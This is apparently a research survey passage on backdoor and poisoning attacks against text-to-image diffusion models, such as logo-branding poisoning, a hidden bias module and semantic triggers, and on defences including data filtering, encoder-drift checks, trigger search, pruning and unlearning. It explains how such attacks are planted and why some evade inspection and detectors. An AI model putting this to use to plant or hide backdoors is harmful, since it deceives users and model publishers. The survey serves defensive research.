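People rarely noticed the altered training pictures. Jang and colleagues asked participants to review 25 altered and 25 original pictures as if selecting training data, and warned them that some had been manipulated. The participants rejected about 0.5% to 1.5% of the pictures as manipulated, at similar rates for altered and original ones. GPT-4o rejected about 6% of the altered pictures, close to its rate for the originals. Both the participants and GPT-4o easily spotted logos that the researchers had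 simply pasted on.

The judges who looked at the generated images, by contrast, knew what the logo looked like and had to say whether it was there. Their answers confirm that the logos appeared, but don't show whether an ordinary user would notice them. The attack's commercial value also depends on people coming to prefer a brand they have seen often. Jang and colleagues cite psychological research on this effect but didn't test it with their images.

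Ordinary quality checks would not reveal the attack, since the CLIP score was 0.314 for a model trained on the original Midjourney pictures and 0.313 for one trained on the altered ones. The logos can also spread without further work by the attacker. Jang and colleagues trained new models on images generated by the poisoned models, without filtering out the logos. In three trials where 43% to 51% of the first model's images contained the logo, 35% to 43% of the second model's did. In a fourth trial, the rate fell from 18% to 7%.

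### A bias added to every prompt

The implicit bias injection attack (IBI) is the plug-in module by Huang and colleagues that shifts every prompt's vectors. It is meant to give pictures a general tendency, such as a negative mood, which can show up differently in each one. In their examples, a woman on a tennis court looks more serious, a dog's ears droop and a truck looks more run-down.

To find the direction of a bias, Huang and colleagues compare the vectors of neutral sentences with those of biased versions of the same sentences:

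v_diff = average of (v_biased − v_neutral)

Differences that are specific to one sentence tend to cancel out in the average, while what the biased versions have in common remains. Adding v_diff to a new prompt's vectors shifts them in the same direction. But a fixed shift is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others, so a small network adjusts it:

v_new = v_user + w(v_user) ⊙ v_diff

Here w(v_user) is a set of weights that depends on the user's prompt, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose v_diff is (2, −1) and the weights for a prompt are (0.5, 1). The module then adds (1, −1), turning a prompt vector of (4, 3) into (5, 2). The real vectors are much longer, but the calculation is the same.

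The main test used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1,000 neutral captions about people. For each caption, the researchers generated a normal and a biased image from the same starting noise. A vision-language model judged whether the biased image was more negative, more positive or about the same. As a baseline, it compared normal images with identical copies. The table shows the results for a negative bias, including tests where a module trained on sentences about people was tested on animals and natural scenes.

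| Model and subject | Identical pair: "more negative" | Identical pair: "more positive" | With negative bias: "more negative" | With negative bias: "more positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, people | 14.4% | 6.7% | 80.2% | 12.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, animals | 9.2% | 1.2% | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, nature | 8.1% | 3.4% | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| SDXL, people | 1.7% | 46.9% | 35.1% | 33.4% |
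| SDXL, animals | 2.7% | 26.1% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| SDXL, nature | 1.4% | 30.0% | 92.2% | 7.6% |

The two images in each baseline pair are identical, yet the judge reported a difference in mood in about 21% of the pairs for people on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and nearly 49% on SDXL. The judge's errors explain the SDXL result better than the model's tendency to draw positive pictures, to which Huang and colleagues attribute it. That tendency wouldn't make a picture more positive than its own copy. Most of the increases in the table are too large for such errors to explain, but the result for people on SDXL is hard to interpret.

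A separate human study with 24 participants provides better evidence. Each participant saw 20 pairs of images, with a normal image and an altered one in random order. When asked which image was more likely to contain an implanted bias, they chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the normal one 35.7%, and were otherwise unsure. When asked which looked more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the normal one 8.9%.

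The participants could therefore see the mood but didn't recognise it as tampering. They also saw a normal version beside each altered image, which a real user wouldn't. The study measured how people perceived the images, not whether the images influenced their opinions, so the concern that such a module could gradually change people's beliefs remains untested.

The module barely affected standard quality measures. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the CLIP score was 0.363 without the module and 0.364 with the negative bias, and FID changed from 39.3 to 39.1. Two existing methods for removing bias barely reduced the module's effect. The rate of "more negative" judgements fell from 80.2% to 78.2% with one and 79.6% with the other, and the second reduced the CLIP score to 0.139. Huang and colleagues explain that these methods correct particular words, whereas the module biases the whole sentence.

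### Whether these attacks are backdoors

Silent Branding and IBI have much in common with backdoors. In each attack, someone plants a hidden behaviour in a model and chooses the target, and the model still passes ordinary quality checks. The altered model can also reach the victim by the same routes as a backdoored one.

Attacks with and without triggers are not always clearly distinct. Jang and colleagues added a trigger to their attack by altering only pictures of backpacks or by adding a phrase to the captions. The condition that activates an attack can also lie outside the prompt, as when a service provider applies the IBI module only to certain internet addresses.

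The case against calling manipulations without a trigger backdoors is that they have no dormant state in their basic form. If the attacker wants the logo or mood to appear for every prompt, no prompt can trigger it by mistake, so a false trigger rate is meaningless.

An attack can involve both data poisoning and a trigger, because poisoning is a way to put a behaviour into a model and a trigger determines when that behaviour appears. Jang and colleagues distinguish backdoor attacks from data poisoning by access, saying that backdoor attacks need the model's weights or control over how it runs, while poisoning needs only the dataset. That doesn't work well as a general rule, because Naseh and colleagues' composite triggers can also be introduced through data alone.

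The term "backdoor" is therefore clearer when reserved for attacks that activate only under some condition, and Silent Branding is better called trigger-free poisoning. IBI is a trigger-free bias attack in its basic form, but a backdoor in the broader sense when a provider uses it selectively. Anyone deciding whether to trust a model still needs to consider all of these attacks.

Whether an attack needs a trigger also affects how it gets past inspection. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned adapters on the sharing sites Civitai and Liblib. Users choose adapters largely by their preview images and download counts, and the sites check only the images and text. One version of the attack produces harmful images only when the prompt contains a secret key, so the previews look normal. A trigger-free attack is active during inspection, so it can pass only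 if its effect is easy to overlook.

A tester is therefore much more likely to produce the target of a trigger-free attack by chance. If a logo appears in 45% of images, ten images have a 99.7% chance of including it at least once. Even if it appears in only 10.5%, the chance is about 67%. But the tester may not notice a small, unfamiliar symbol or realise that it keeps appearing. An unrequested logo isn't proof of tampering on its own, since ordinary training pictures contain logos too.

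A defender who looks only for triggers would miss these attacks. Searching for suspicious words doesn't help if every prompt is affected. Rewording the prompt should leave the logo or mood in place, and the images can still vary as much as usual, so a method like UFID has no unusual similarity to detect. Attention-map detectors rely on finding a token that dominates the others, but neither attack needs one.

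Comparing a model's outputs for different prompts doesn't help either, because no prompt is unaffected and can serve as a baseline. A detector that learns what is normal from the altered model would treat the bias as normal. Even a conditional backdoor can slightly shift a text encoder's output for ordinary prompts, but a defender needs a clean encoder to see the shift. Detecting a trigger-free attack likewise requires an outside reference, such as an unaltered copy of the model or images from the same service at a different internet address.

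## Checking the data and the model before use, and repairing it

The simplest check on a model is to find out where its files came from. It works equally well for every kind of trigger, because it doesn't involve searching for one. Publishers can post a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. If the code computed from a downloaded copy matches, nobody has altered the file since the publisher computed the checksum.

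Users learn more by comparing each part of a generator separately with the original. TwT and Rickrolling alter only the text encoder, so a matching encoder rules out both. SemBD and EvilEdit alter only projection matrices in the denoising network, so a match there rules out those two. If a part doesn't match, the user can often replace it with the original, which removes the backdoor even if nobody finds the trigger.

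A file that matches the published original can still contain a backdoor that the publisher planted, or one that entered through training data from the web. Many useful files have no original to match. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that downloads a tampered model from a public repository, fine-tunes it on private data and offers it as a service. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the company's version no longer matches any published file.

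Adapters have the same problem, and the attack by Chen and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3 shows that a small file is no reassurance.

### Filtering the training data

Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model can also check the training pictures and captions. The most common automatic check uses CLIP, which turns a picture into a vector **a** and its caption into a vector **b**. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between them:

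cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. LAION-400M contains only pairs that scored above 0.3, which is 30 on the scale often used for CLIP scores. Web captions often have little to do with their pictures, and this filter removes many of those pairs.

The filter can also remove dirty-label poison without knowing the trigger, since the mismatch is visible in each image-caption pair. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes attacks with mismatched pairs as often easy to detect.

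The composite attack by Naseh and colleagues has no such mismatch, because its captions are accurate but don't mention the target. Every picture contains details that its caption leaves out, so a filter that penalised omissions would reject almost everything. Naseh and colleagues used the 0.3 threshold to select their samples, so filtering at that threshold would remove none of them.

Naseh and colleagues also found that LAION-400M contains too few suitable pairs in their categories to build an attack. A few hundred poisoned samples could therefore outnumber genuine samples for the same two words.

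*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three other ways to clean training data, all developed for CLIP-like models. One removes samples that have unusually few close neighbours, another pairs pictures with different captions during training, and the third separates the data into safe and risky parts. All three need access to the training data, which is usually private. A picture of a doctor reading is also an ordinary sample with a true caption, so it may not stand out under any of these methods.

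Several attacks in the earlier sections use no poisoned images. SemBD edits weights directly, and TwT trains the encoder on sentences alone. No filter on image-caption pairs can detect these attacks.

### Drift in the text encoder

If someone else trained the model, the user can only examine the finished model. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked for damage to the model's responses to prompts that contain no trigger. In one example, a Rickrolling backdoor that linked a trigger to black-and-white pictures also damaged the model's ability to produce them when asked normally, so the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a cat in colour.

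Their method, SEMAD, measures this damage in two ways. The first compares the vectors that a clean encoder and a suspect encoder produce for the same prompt x:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_suspect(x))

The semantic drift score (SDS) is one minus the cosine between the two encoders' vectors, so it is 0 when the encoders agree completely and 0.05 when the cosine is 0.95. The second measure generates an image with each encoder from the same starting noise, then uses a separate clean CLIP model to test how well each image fits the prompt.

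Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects with six style descriptions, such as "grayscale photo", to get 120 prompts related to the target. They compared these with 120 control prompts that used neutral words such as "photo". For the black-and-white backdoor, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as much as the controls on average. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that produced blurry pictures and 1.50 for one that produced a dog.

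The images confirmed the damage for the black-and-white target. For some related prompts, the agreement between image and text fell by 0.10, or about a third, while the controls barely changed. The difference between the two groups was significant for this target (p < 0.001) but not for the dog (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected dog prompts were still damaged, but the evidence is weak. At the 5th percentile, agreement fell by 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for controls, and at the 1st percentile the controls did slightly worse.

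They explain the spread with an approximation from calculus:

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J δ

Here Δf is the drift, meaning the difference between the suspect and clean vectors, x₀ is the target description, δ is a small change to it, and J describes how quickly the drift grows as the prompt moves away from x₀. The attacker's training pulls triggered prompts towards the target and is meant to leave ordinary prompts where they were. The target therefore hardly moves, and Δf(x₀) stays small. But if J is large, nearby meanings move a lot. Measurements around the black-and-white target showed that the drift changed faster there than elsewhere, and mostly in a few shared directions, so many related prompts moved together.

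The usual quality scores still look normal, because few captions in a general test set mention black-and-white photography.

The triggers in these experiments were mostly single tokens, and the damaged region of meaning surrounds the target. This weakens the apparent fit between the method and semantic triggers, which are themselves regions of meaning. The closest test to a semantic trigger used Nightshade, with 100 mislabelled pictures teaching a model to draw cats for "dog". Prompts with "dog" drifted most, prompts about cats drifted less, and unrelated prompts hardly drifted. Chen and Zhu found a similar pattern in Noisy Alignment, an attack on image classifiers, where pictures of other birds drifted even more than those of the target species. They did not test word pairs, sentence structures, emotions or scenes.

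Chen and colleagues froze the text encoder in SemBD, so the two encoders are identical and the drift score is zero for every prompt, including the trigger. EvilEdit and BadT2I would also score zero for this reason. Word-pair and emotion backdoors planted by fine-tuning could produce drift only if the attacker trained the encoder as well as the denoising network.

TwT is a better candidate because it does alter the encoder. When Chen and colleagues tested it alongside SemBD, the CLIP score on harmless prompts fell from 26.44 to 15.85 and FID rose from 24.49 to 48.70. Damage that severe should show up as drift. However, Zhang and colleagues had measured a much smaller rise in FID, so the amount of drift probably depends on how the attacker trains TwT.

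An auditor who doesn't know the target can still look for drift by running many varied prompts through both encoders. This takes little compute because it requires no images. But SEMAD needs a clean encoder, and anyone who has one could use it instead of the suspect one. The comparison is therefore most useful when the suspect encoder has been customised and its owner wants to keep the changes. However, harmless customisation can also change how an encoder represents a group of related prompts. Chen and Zhu included a harmlessly fine-tuned encoder as a reference, and images generated with it fitted general prompts about as well as before, but they had trained it on general captions, not on one particular style.

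How an attacker plants a backdoor also matters. Textual inversion, a form of personalization, adjusts only the vector for a single new token in the encoder. Chen and Zhu found that after this kind of attack, images still matched harmless prompts almost as well as before.

### Searching an encoder for a trigger

AMDET, the method in *Assimilation Matters*, doesn't require a clean encoder. It comes from the same four researchers who developed T2IShield and TwT. They noticed that in a backdoored encoder, the vectors for all the tokens in a triggered prompt become very similar, with an average cosine similarity typically around 0.8, clearly higher than for harmless prompts. Tokens normally draw much of their information from a marker at the start of the prompt. In a triggered prompt they draw it from the trigger instead, so the trigger's meaning dominates the whole prompt.

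AMDET inserts an artificial vector near the start of ordinary prompts and adjusts it step by step to make the other tokens' vectors alike. This avoids trying every possible trigger, which would take too long, as with word pairs. The defender also doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has. If the search finds a vector that makes the other tokens' vectors alike in many different prompts, the encoder may contain a backdoor. The defender doesn't have to turn the vector back into words.

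Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 3,600 encoders, some with backdoors and some with only harmless fine-tuning. Its F1 score was 89.90%. A high F1 score means that most of the encoders AMDET flagged had backdoors and that it flagged most of the backdoored ones. One scan took about five minutes on a single graphics card.

AMDET also found vectors that behave like triggers in OpenAI's original CLIP, where nobody had planted any. It distinguishes these from planted backdoors by examining how the search objective changes around each vector. An auditor who skipped this step might wrongly accuse a clean model's publisher of planting a backdoor.

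AMDET assumes a fixed trigger that controls the output whenever it appears in a prompt. A Cyrillic o fits this assumption well, but a sentence structure can't be inserted into an arbitrary prompt as a single vector. Inserting anything may even deactivate TwT's backdoor. AMDET also examines only the text encoder, so it can't find SemBD. A clean result therefore rules out much less than readers might infer from its F1 score.

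### Traces in the weights

A check that looks at how the attacker changed the weights could in principle work for any trigger. This is one of the ideas behind *STEDiff*, which Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that planting a backdoor concentrates unusually large updates in certain weights, which they call the enrichment phenomenon, and that only some of the denoising steps matter much for planting it. Their detector, STEDF, combines the pattern in the weights with differences between denoising steps.

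Pan and colleagues report a best-case detection rate of 99.8%. Li and colleagues, who developed the method in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, later tested STEDF on five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack.

| Attack | Trigger | STEDF's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Invisible character or fixed sentence | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 98.0% |
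| MasqLoRA | "cool car" | 97.5% |
| Rickrolling | Cyrillic o | 96.2% |
| STEBA | Fixed phrase | 89.3% |

STEDF did worst on STEBA, an attack that Pan and colleagues introduced together with the detector, though its results are still high. Li and colleagues describe STEDF as a way to tell malicious models from benign ones, but they measure how well it tells triggered prompts from harmless ones. A user deciding whether to install a model has no triggered prompts to test, and these accuracies don't measure how often STEDF would wrongly flag a clean model.

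All five triggers are also fixed strings. A backdoor triggered by a meaning must change the weights too, so it might leave a similar pattern. SemBD changes only the projection matrices, which could make its changes easier to find. But its second training requirement keeps the keys and values of incomplete scenes close to the originals, which could spread or weaken the pattern. The detector has not yet been run on such a model.

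### Fine-tuning and pruning

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may repair it anyway. The two usual methods, fine-tuning on clean data and removing part of the network, don't require knowing the trigger.

Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on 5,000 to 50,000 clean samples, and the output remained biased. TwT succeeded 85.5% of the time after 500 steps of fine-tuning, down from 97.5%. SemBD's success rate stayed above 90% whether Chen and colleagues retrained all the weights on clean data or trained only a small LoRA adapter.

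This is not very surprising, because training mainly changes a model's responses to prompts like those in the training data. If none of the clean captions contains the trigger, the training includes no example that corrects the model's response to it. Naseh and colleagues found so few suitable pairs among LAION-400M's 400 million samples that a random selection of 50,000 would probably contain hardly any. SemBD's complete scene is probably even rarer. Clean training had more effect in Duan and colleagues' preference-training study, where the clean prompts contained the trigger word.

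The company in the *Backdoor Sentinel* scenario therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on its private data has removed the backdoor. In normal use, the model would look the same to the company whether or not the backdoor survived.

Pruning removes a share of a network's weights. Defenders hope the backdoor relies on weights that ordinary prompts hardly use, so that it disappears before the model's normal abilities do. Chen and colleagues pruned increasing shares of the weights in a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model containing the SemBD backdoor. For comparison, the clean model had a CLIP score of 26.44 and an FID of 24.49.

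| Share pruned | Attack success rate | CLIP score on harmless prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25.32 | 23.83 |
| 10% | 98% | 24.49 | 27.06 |
| 20% | 100% | 24.13 | 27.16 |
| 30% | 97% | 23.23 | 27.26 |
| 40% | 63% | 21.89 | 29.52 |
| 50% | 0% | 17.36 | 47.53 |
| 60% | 0% | 18.40 | 45.10 |
| 70% | 0% | 20.58 | 35.46 |
| 80% | 0% | 20.35 | 40.33 |
| 90% | 0% | 16.42 | 64.48 |

Pruning up to 30% lowers the CLIP score by about two points and barely weakens the backdoor. Going from 30% to 40% offers the best trade-off in the table, as the success rate falls by 34 points while FID rises by only 2.3, but the backdoor still works on most triggered prompts. The next step removes it completely, but FID rises by 18 points and the CLIP score falls by 4.5. Because the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities fail at nearly the same pruning level, no setting removes the backdoor while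 preserving those abilities.

Oddly, the model does better at 70% pruning than at 50%. If these results are reliable, 70% is the better choice for someone set on pruning, but FID would still be 35.46 instead of 23.83, and the images would match their prompts much less closely. The irregular pattern could also mean that scores for such badly damaged models vary a lot between runs.

Pruning may have reduced the success rate to zero without removing the link between trigger and target. The target was a complicated picture, an astronaut on a horse on Mars, and a model that can no longer draw proper images from ordinary captions may be unable to draw that either. Asking the pruned model directly for an astronaut on a horse would help show whether pruning removed the link or damaged the model's ability to draw the target.

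A real defender is worse off than the table implies, because they can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. They can see only the quality scores, so the natural choice would be to prune until image quality begins to drop, perhaps at 30% or 40%. The backdoor still works 97% of the time at 30% pruning and 63% of the time at 40%.

### Unlearning a known trigger

Repair works much better if the defender can identify the model's errors and train it to correct them. *Sealing The Backdoor* uses knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher model. The tampered model serves as both, because it still generates normal images when the trigger is absent.

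The defender takes an ordinary prompt, such as "golden retriever puppy", and makes a second version with the trigger added. The teacher receives the ordinary prompt and the student receives the triggered one. Training then changes the student's denoising network to reduce

L = (1 − α) L_pred + α L_attn

L_pred is the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's noise estimates. L_attn is the same kind of difference between their attention maps. α sets the balance between the two, and its best value was 0.5. With α = 1, which leaves only L_attn, the repair failed on all 50 test prompts.

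The trigger's tokens are missing from the teacher's prompt, so the teacher has no attention maps to copy for them. The researchers tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the trigger's influence over the image; a black map, which removes its influence; and the map of a random word. They tested each version on BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a small patch or a black-and-white style as the target. People judged whether images from 100 triggered prompts still showed the target.

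| Repair | Patch removed | Style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, trigger's map replaced by noise | 100% | 85% |
| Distillation, trigger's map replaced by black | 98% | 93% |
| Distillation, trigger's map replaced by a random word's | 45% | 76% |
| Distillation without attention maps | 97% | 90% |
| Fine-tuning on the original pictures with triggered prompts | 97% | 81% |
| Concept erasure, a general method for removing unwanted content | 20% | 59% |

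With only 100 prompts, a difference of three percentage points could be chance, so the attention maps may not remove more backdoors than plain distillation does. In the sample images, they keep the repaired picture closer to the original. A black map is the safer choice for a defender who doesn't know what kind of target to expect, since it did well on both kinds.

For the trigger "New Trigger", knowing only "New" was enough to remove the patch from 99% of images, and knowing only "Trigger" was enough for 95%. Not needing the full trigger makes the method more practical for strings, but triggers that are not strings pose a different problem.

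The method needs a second prompt that means the same thing but doesn't activate the backdoor. Deleting a meaningless trigger string provides one, but deleting "reading" from "a doctor reading a book" changes the request, so the student would learn to ignore part of what users ask for. With SemBD, any faithful rewording of the scene should also activate the backdoor, leaving no clean output from the tampered model for the student to copy.

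A defender who knew TwT's trigger structure could write the same request in a different structure. But the method retrains only the denoising network, and TwT's altered encoder gives that network nearly the same vectors for a triggered prompt as for a genuine request for the target, such as the Eiffel Tower at midnight. If the network learned to draw something else for those vectors, it would also fail on genuine requests, so the defender would have to repair the encoder instead.

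Even a successful repair may leave other damage behind. Chen and Zhu argue that methods that erase a trigger change the response to that trigger but don't correct the drift in neighbouring meanings. For example, a black-and-white backdoor in the encoder could stop working while ordinary requests for black-and-white pictures still failed. They recommend realigning the encoder with a clean one on a wide range of prompts. Their argument about the aims of such repairs is theoretical, but it is a good reason to test prompts close in meaning to the target, as well as the trigger, after a repair.

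### Repair from one suspicious prompt

*Backdoor Sentinel* needs less information than distillation does. The defender must have one prompt that activates the backdoor, but doesn't have to know which part of the prompt is responsible. The system has a detector to find such a prompt and a separate repair method.

The detector uses the noise estimates that the model makes at every step of generation. In a normal run, successive estimates are similar. When a backdoor pulls the image towards its target, they can change abruptly. For each step t, Wang and colleagues measure the average squared difference between neighbouring estimates:

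TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, although a higher value means less consistency. The defender runs 500 clean prompts to find the usual mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step, then sets a limit of

τ_t = μ_t + k_t σ_t

The factor k_t ranges from 2.5 at steps where normal runs vary most to 6 at steps where they are very steady. The larger factor prevents false alarms at the steady steps, where a tiny fluctuation can be several standard deviations. Suppose the mean at a step is 0.010 and the standard deviation is 0.002. With k_t = 2.5, the limit is 0.015, and a value of 0.017 at that step is enough to flag the prompt.

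The company that runs the service can give an outside auditor these noise estimates without handing over the weights. Across five attacks, the detector classified 86.1% of prompts correctly, compared with 75.1% for the best existing method tested. Accuracy ranged from 96.2% for VillanDiffusion to 74.4% for EvilEdit, which changes only one object. The auditor must use the same guidance strength, the factor that exaggerates the prompt's effect, for the clean runs and the suspicious one, because detection became much worse when the two differed.

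Once the detector has flagged a prompt, the repair has four steps:

1. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt. It keeps the original text and adds objects, scenery or styles before or after it, so any trigger in the text stays intact.
2. The suspect model and a separate reference model each generate a picture for every version. The reference can be a different kind of model and needs no general guarantee of safety, provided that it draws the flagged prompt properly.
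3. The defender trains the suspect model to produce the reference pictures when it receives these prompts.
4. The same training pushes the model's noise estimates for the reference pictures away from its estimates for the bad ones, to break up the path that leads to the target.

The last two steps together minimise L_ref + λ L_decouple, where L_ref is the ordinary training error on the reference pictures, L_decouple is the cosine between the two sets of noise estimates, and λ is 0.1. Training covers only a range of denoising steps around those where the detector found something unusual. This range was the first 20% of the process for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and the personalization attack. The repair takes about three minutes on one powerful graphics card.

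The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID in this test compares images from harmless prompts with those of a clean model.

| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0% | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, fixed sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| Personalization | 92.9% | 2% | 54.80 | 35.11 |
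| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 42.89 | 42.40 |

In three of the four cases, the repair moved the images further from the clean model's, raising FID by 4 to 8 points, a modest loss of quality compared with pruning. The average FID does not show this loss because the repair improved FID in the fourth case, the personalization attack, which had badly damaged the model.

Both of the method's distinctive features greatly reduced the attack success rate. Without the term that separates good and bad estimates, the average attack success rate after repair was 39.2%. It was 29.7% when the same amount of training was spread over all the denoising steps. Two methods that edit the trigger's meaning out of the model left average rates of 23.2% and 48.5%, and the more effective one also raised FID to 90.21.

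All the triggers in these tests were fixed strings. To check whether the repair was thorough, Wang and colleagues repeated the BadT2I trigger up to five times in a prompt, and it worked only about 0.1% of the time. This shows that the model had unlearned that string, but it doesn't show whether the repair would work on a trigger that can take many forms.

The method seems suitable for a word pair because both words remain in all 100 versions. But the reference pictures would have to be free of the bias, and the defender would have to recognise the bias to check this. TwT is more difficult because added words can break the sentence structure that triggers it. The suspect model would then draw many of the 100 pictures normally, leaving the training little to correct. Retraining the denoising network would also leave TwT's altered encoder in place.

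SemBD should remain active when someone adds scenery around the original sentence, and the reference model supplies the clean pictures that distillation lacks. But all 100 versions contain the same wording of the scene, and the repair experiment in *EmoAttack* suggests that one wording may not be enough. A defender would probably need several independent wordings, and should test the repaired model on others not used in training.

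The method also needs a prompt already known to activate the backdoor. If the target is too subtle or rare for users to report, the defender depends on a detector to recognise the triggered prompt when it arrives.

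## Screening prompts when the model's internals can be read

People who run a downloaded model can read its internal values during every generation, so they can check prompts for triggers as they arrive. Several detectors use these values to compute a suspicion score for each prompt and flag the prompt when the score crosses a threshold.

Researchers mainly rate these detectors by accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of all test prompts, triggered and harmless, that the detector classifies correctly at its chosen threshold. Test sets are usually half triggered, so guessing scores 50%. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing scores 50% here too. If a detector has a high AUROC but low accuracy, it ranks prompts well but its threshold is in the wrong place.

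### How alike the attention maps are

T2IShield relies on the assimilation effect, in which a trigger makes the other words' attention maps resemble its own. After a complete run of 50 denoising steps, it averages each token's map over all the steps. The simpler of its two detectors then computes

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map for token i, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. F is the average distance between a token's map and the mean map. A low F means that the maps are alike, and the detector flags the prompt.

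Suppose an image has only four positions. For a harmless prompt, the map for "dog" is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the map for "umbrella" is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Their mean is (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5). Each map differs from the mean by 0.4 in two places, so F is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. If a trigger makes the maps more alike, such as (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6), the differences shrink to 0.1 and F falls to about 0.14. Real maps have many more positions, so their F values are larger.

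Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 because it gave the best results on prompts already labeled as triggered or harmless. At that setting, the detector caught 97.8% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts and 95.8% of VillanDiffusion's. But a third of the prompts it flagged in the VillanDiffusion test were harmless, compared with 7.5% in the Rickrolling test. If each test had equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, the detector flagged about 49% of the harmless prompts in the VillanDiffusion test and about 8% in the Rickrolling test. VillanDiffusion's fine-tuning may have changed the maps for harmless prompts too. If so, one fixed threshold can't suit every model.

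F measures how much the maps vary but not in what way. The second detector uses their covariance, which captures more of the pattern. It condenses each map to 20 numbers, sᵢ, that preserve most of the variation, and computes

C = (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ

Each entry of the matrix C measures how strongly two of the 20 numbers rise and fall together from token to token. The detector takes the logarithm of C, so that ordinary distances between matrices become meaningful, and passes the result to a linear classifier. The classifier learned to distinguish harmless prompts from triggered ones using 3,000 examples of each.

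The covariance detector had a higher F1 score than the norm on VillanDiffusion (86.9% against 78.0%) and a slightly lower one on Rickrolling (90.8% against 95.0%). The test triggers and targets were new, but they came from the same two attacks as the training examples. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on VillanDiffusion alone, it caught only 67.6% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts, down from 85.8%. A defender who faces an unknown attack has no triggered examples to train on.

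The calculations take about a hundredth of a second, but they need the averaged maps, which exist only when the image is finished. T2IShield can therefore stop a service from delivering a bad image, but it can't save the compute used to generate it.

Neither calculation requires the trigger to be a word. Both rely on the maps becoming alike, and whether that happens depends heavily on the target. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues tested the norm detector on two versions of Rickrolling. Its AUROC was 95.4% when the target replaced the whole image and 50.3%, no better than guessing, when the target changed only the style.

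In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), T2IShield's developers switched from studying the finished maps to studying how the maps change during generation. CLIP puts a marker at the end of every prompt, whose vector summarises the whole text. They found that the marker's map usually changes faster than the other tokens' maps in a harmless generation and more slowly in a triggered one. Their simpler measure subtracts the other tokens' average change from the marker's change and sums the results over a few steps. A more elaborate version also models how the maps influence one another. Across five attacks, including the syntactic attack TwT, the method reached an average AUROC of 87.7%.

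### How strongly the network reacts to each word

NaviT2I (Zhai et al., ICCV 2025) replaces one token of the prompt at a time with padding, an empty placeholder, and runs only the first denoising step, starting from the same noise as for the full prompt. For each layer of the network, it averages the absolute differences between the outputs for the altered and full prompts. The sum of these averages, δₖ, measures the total effect of replacing token k.

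Hiding an important word changes more than hiding a minor one, even in a clean model. NaviT2I therefore divides the reaction by Dₖ, the distance between the text encoder's vectors for the two prompts:

Vₖ = δₖ / Dₖ

The prompt's score compares the largest of these values with the ordinary ones:

S = max(V) / mean(V′)

V′ contains only the values below the 75th percentile. Suppose a prompt has five content words with values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. V′ then contains the first three, whose average is 1.1, so the score is 1.4 / 1.1, or about 1.3. If the last word were a trigger with a value of 6.0, the score would be about 5.5.

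Zhai and colleagues give two reasons for using only the first step. They prove that, in a well-trained model, the prompt's influence on the noise estimate shrinks rapidly as the image becomes cleaner. They also switched between a triggered prompt and a harmless one partway through generation, in both directions. In their examples, the finished image followed the prompt used in the early steps, even when the other prompt was used for more steps.

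A typical caption in the test had six content words, so NaviT2I needed seven single steps, one for the full prompt and one for each masked version. This took 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for T2IShield. The check runs before generation, so a service can refuse the prompt without generating an image. Longer prompts need more steps, and one with 30 content words would need 31.

The defender sets the threshold at μ + 1.2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for some harmless prompts. This requires no triggered examples. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. Chen and colleagues measured 9.8% on a clean model. A service with a million prompts a day would get around 100,000 false alarms, so NaviT2I at this setting makes more sense as a first filter than as a basis for blocking users.

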